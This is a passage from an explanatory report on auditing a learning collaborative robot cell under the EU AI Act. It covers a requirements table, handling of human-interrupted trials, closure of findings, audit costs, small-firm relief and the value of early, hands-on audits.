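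| **Oversight:** workers are informed, trained and consulted | Now | Risk assessment, training records, minutes of consultations | Employer | For new staff and after changes to the cell | Somebody works at the bench without knowing how to switch off learning |
| **Oversight:** assigned people can oversee the AI effectively | August 2028 | Staged faults with response times | Integrator and employer | Yearly and after major updates | People miss faults that the manual relies on them to catch |
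| **Robustness:** learning stays within safe limits | January 2027 | Hardware tests at the extremes of position and pace | Integrator | When the part, tool or limits change | The arm stores any value outside its limits |
| **Robustness:** a notified body assesses self-evolving safety functions | January 2027; disputed for a frozen detector | Certificate and detection tests | Detector's supplier or integrator, with the notified body | When changes may affect compliance, and at least every five years | The detector in use differs from the approved version |
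| **Robustness:** the detector stays accurate throughout its life | August 2028 | Separate results for posture, clothing and lighting | Supplier | With every release | One group falls below its pass mark, even if the total improves |
| **Robustness:** the cell's connected products are secure | Partly now; fully from December 2027 | Vulnerability records and update tests | Makers of the connected products | Continuously | A known, exploitable flaw stays open without a fix or restriction |
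| **Transparency:** the arm communicates what it will do and why | January 2027 | A test in which workers predict the next movement | Integrator | When paths or signals change | Workers predict no better than without the signal |
| **Transparency:** workers know what data the cell collects | Now | Privacy notice with purposes and storage periods | Employer | Before any new use | A manager uses comfort data for a performance review |
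| **Transparency:** the instructions state the AI's accuracy and limits | August 2028 | Manual with detection rates for relevant groups | Supplier and integrator | With every release | The manual describes an older version |
| **Transparency:** workers get a notice of learned changes | Voluntary | A test of wrong reaches with and without the notice | Integrator | When the notice or learning rule changes | Small changes add up without a notice |
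| **Accountability:** the cell logs safety decisions and software versions | January 2027 | Replay of a past stop from the log | Integrator, with the employer's help | After updates and changes to storage | Nobody can reconstruct the stop |
| **Accountability:** the provider monitors the AI and reports serious incidents | August 2028 | Monitoring plan and a practice incident | Integrator or supplier | Continuously, with a yearly drill | The arm resumes learning before anybody saves its settings |
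| **Accountability:** firms assess themselves with ALTAI or certify under ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Completed questionnaire or certificate | Any of the firms | Yearly or when the certificate requires it | Nobody can name the person who may shut the cell |

The requirements in the August 2028 rows depend on the final delegated acts and apply only to high-risk AI. New product requirements normally cover machines sold after they take effect, so these would probably apply to the integrator's later cells but not to this one, unless someone substantially modifies it. It still makes sense to collect the evidence, because the supplier has to test the detector anyway and a court may want to see the results after an accident.

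Trial results need to account for runs that people cut short. If workers stop the arm in 20 of 1,000 handovers and the other 980 go well, the failure rate without human help could be anywhere from 0% to 2%, because nobody knows how the 20 would have ended. Yang and colleagues recommend determining whether such runs would have failed where the evidence allows it, and recording the remaining uncertainty.

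They also set a useful standard for closing a finding. The record must include the decision, who made it, the completed action, the result of checking that action and the robot's resulting operating status. For example, if the detector misses kneeling workers in dim light, the finding stays open after the supplier is informed and closes once somebody has fitted a brighter lamp, repeated the test and approved the arm's return to full speed.

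### Costs, small firms and outside assessors

Most published figures on audit effort come from software. In *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a manual audit of a chatbot against the AI Act took 72 hours. Automated checks reproduced all the manual audit's findings in 18 hours, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures the checks flagged.

A robot cell would benefit less, because most of the work is in moving a real arm past obstacles. If its document audit also took 72 hours, the detection test of 30,000 approaches described earlier would take another 500 hours on one cell. Automating the document checks would reduce the total from 572 hours to 518, or by about 9%.

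This puts integrators at a disadvantage. A vision supplier that sells the same detector for 100 cells spreads 500 hours of testing across them, or five hours per cell, while an integrator that trains a detector for one customer has to recover all 500 hours from a single sale. Small integrators will therefore usually do better to buy an assessed detector, but they still have to check that their lighting, camera angle and workers match the supplier's test conditions.

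KIRR Real found that AI development teams are often small, even in large companies, and struggle with the extra work. AI providers and deployers interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) expressed uncertainty, fear and concern about deadlines, though some firms were building the requirements into existing processes. ANYbotics did the same with its information security system, and Innovation Sandbox for AI recommends this approach over starting from scratch.

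The AI Act offers smaller firms simpler documentation, lower assessment fees and free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes. Firms qualify if they have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. How much of this relief remains available for high-risk AI in machinery depends on the delegated acts and the Machinery Regulation's rules.

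Without harmonised standards, outside assessment is more common, and also less predictable because the assessor has to work out suitable tests. Innovation Sandbox for AI estimates that the procedure will take weeks or even months, so an integrator has to arrange it well before delivery. Swiss manufacturers could add to the demand for notified bodies in the EU, because they will need one there from January 2027 unless Switzerland and the EU update their recognition agreement.

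ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) specifies who may audit and certify AI management systems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes that the standard covers the auditor's impartiality but not the technical independence of the auditor's tools or the strength of the evidence. A buyer should therefore ask what the auditor tested.

### Paperwork or better robots?

Sceptics can find support in the pilots. Benbouzid and colleagues cite research showing that ethics guidelines have little influence on developers' decisions, and they acknowledge that audits rely heavily on specifications written by the audited organisation. If the integrator never considered a kneeling worker, an auditor who checks only the integrator's list will miss the problem too. The Swiss project also put considerable effort into legal classification, which does not by itself make a robot stop sooner.

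The chatbot audit shows that a document can achieve little on its own. It found that the system lacked human oversight and continuous risk management. The organisation already had the information to notice this, but nobody had used it to check.

Lucaj and colleagues found that auditing supported both compliance and improvements to the system when it began early. The ALTAI pilots also suggest that early audits help, since GARMI's developers could still start keeping the missing records, whereas some of the calibration project's data could no longer be obtained. Benbouzid and colleagues observed that late audits considerably raise the cost of compliance, but did not quantify the increase. This is reasonable evidence that early audits catch problems while they are cheap to fix. It is still unknown whether they prevent injuries, and finding out would require comparing audited and unaudited robots.

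How auditors work probably matters as much as when they do it. Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish information that developers disclose from experiments that auditors run. In the earlier accident, the integrator had calculated the protective distance for 1.0 metre per second but let the arm learn speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second. An auditor reading the risk assessment would have seen a correct calculation, but testing the arm by standing at the bench and repeatedly reaching for parts early would have revealed the mistake in about eight minutes.
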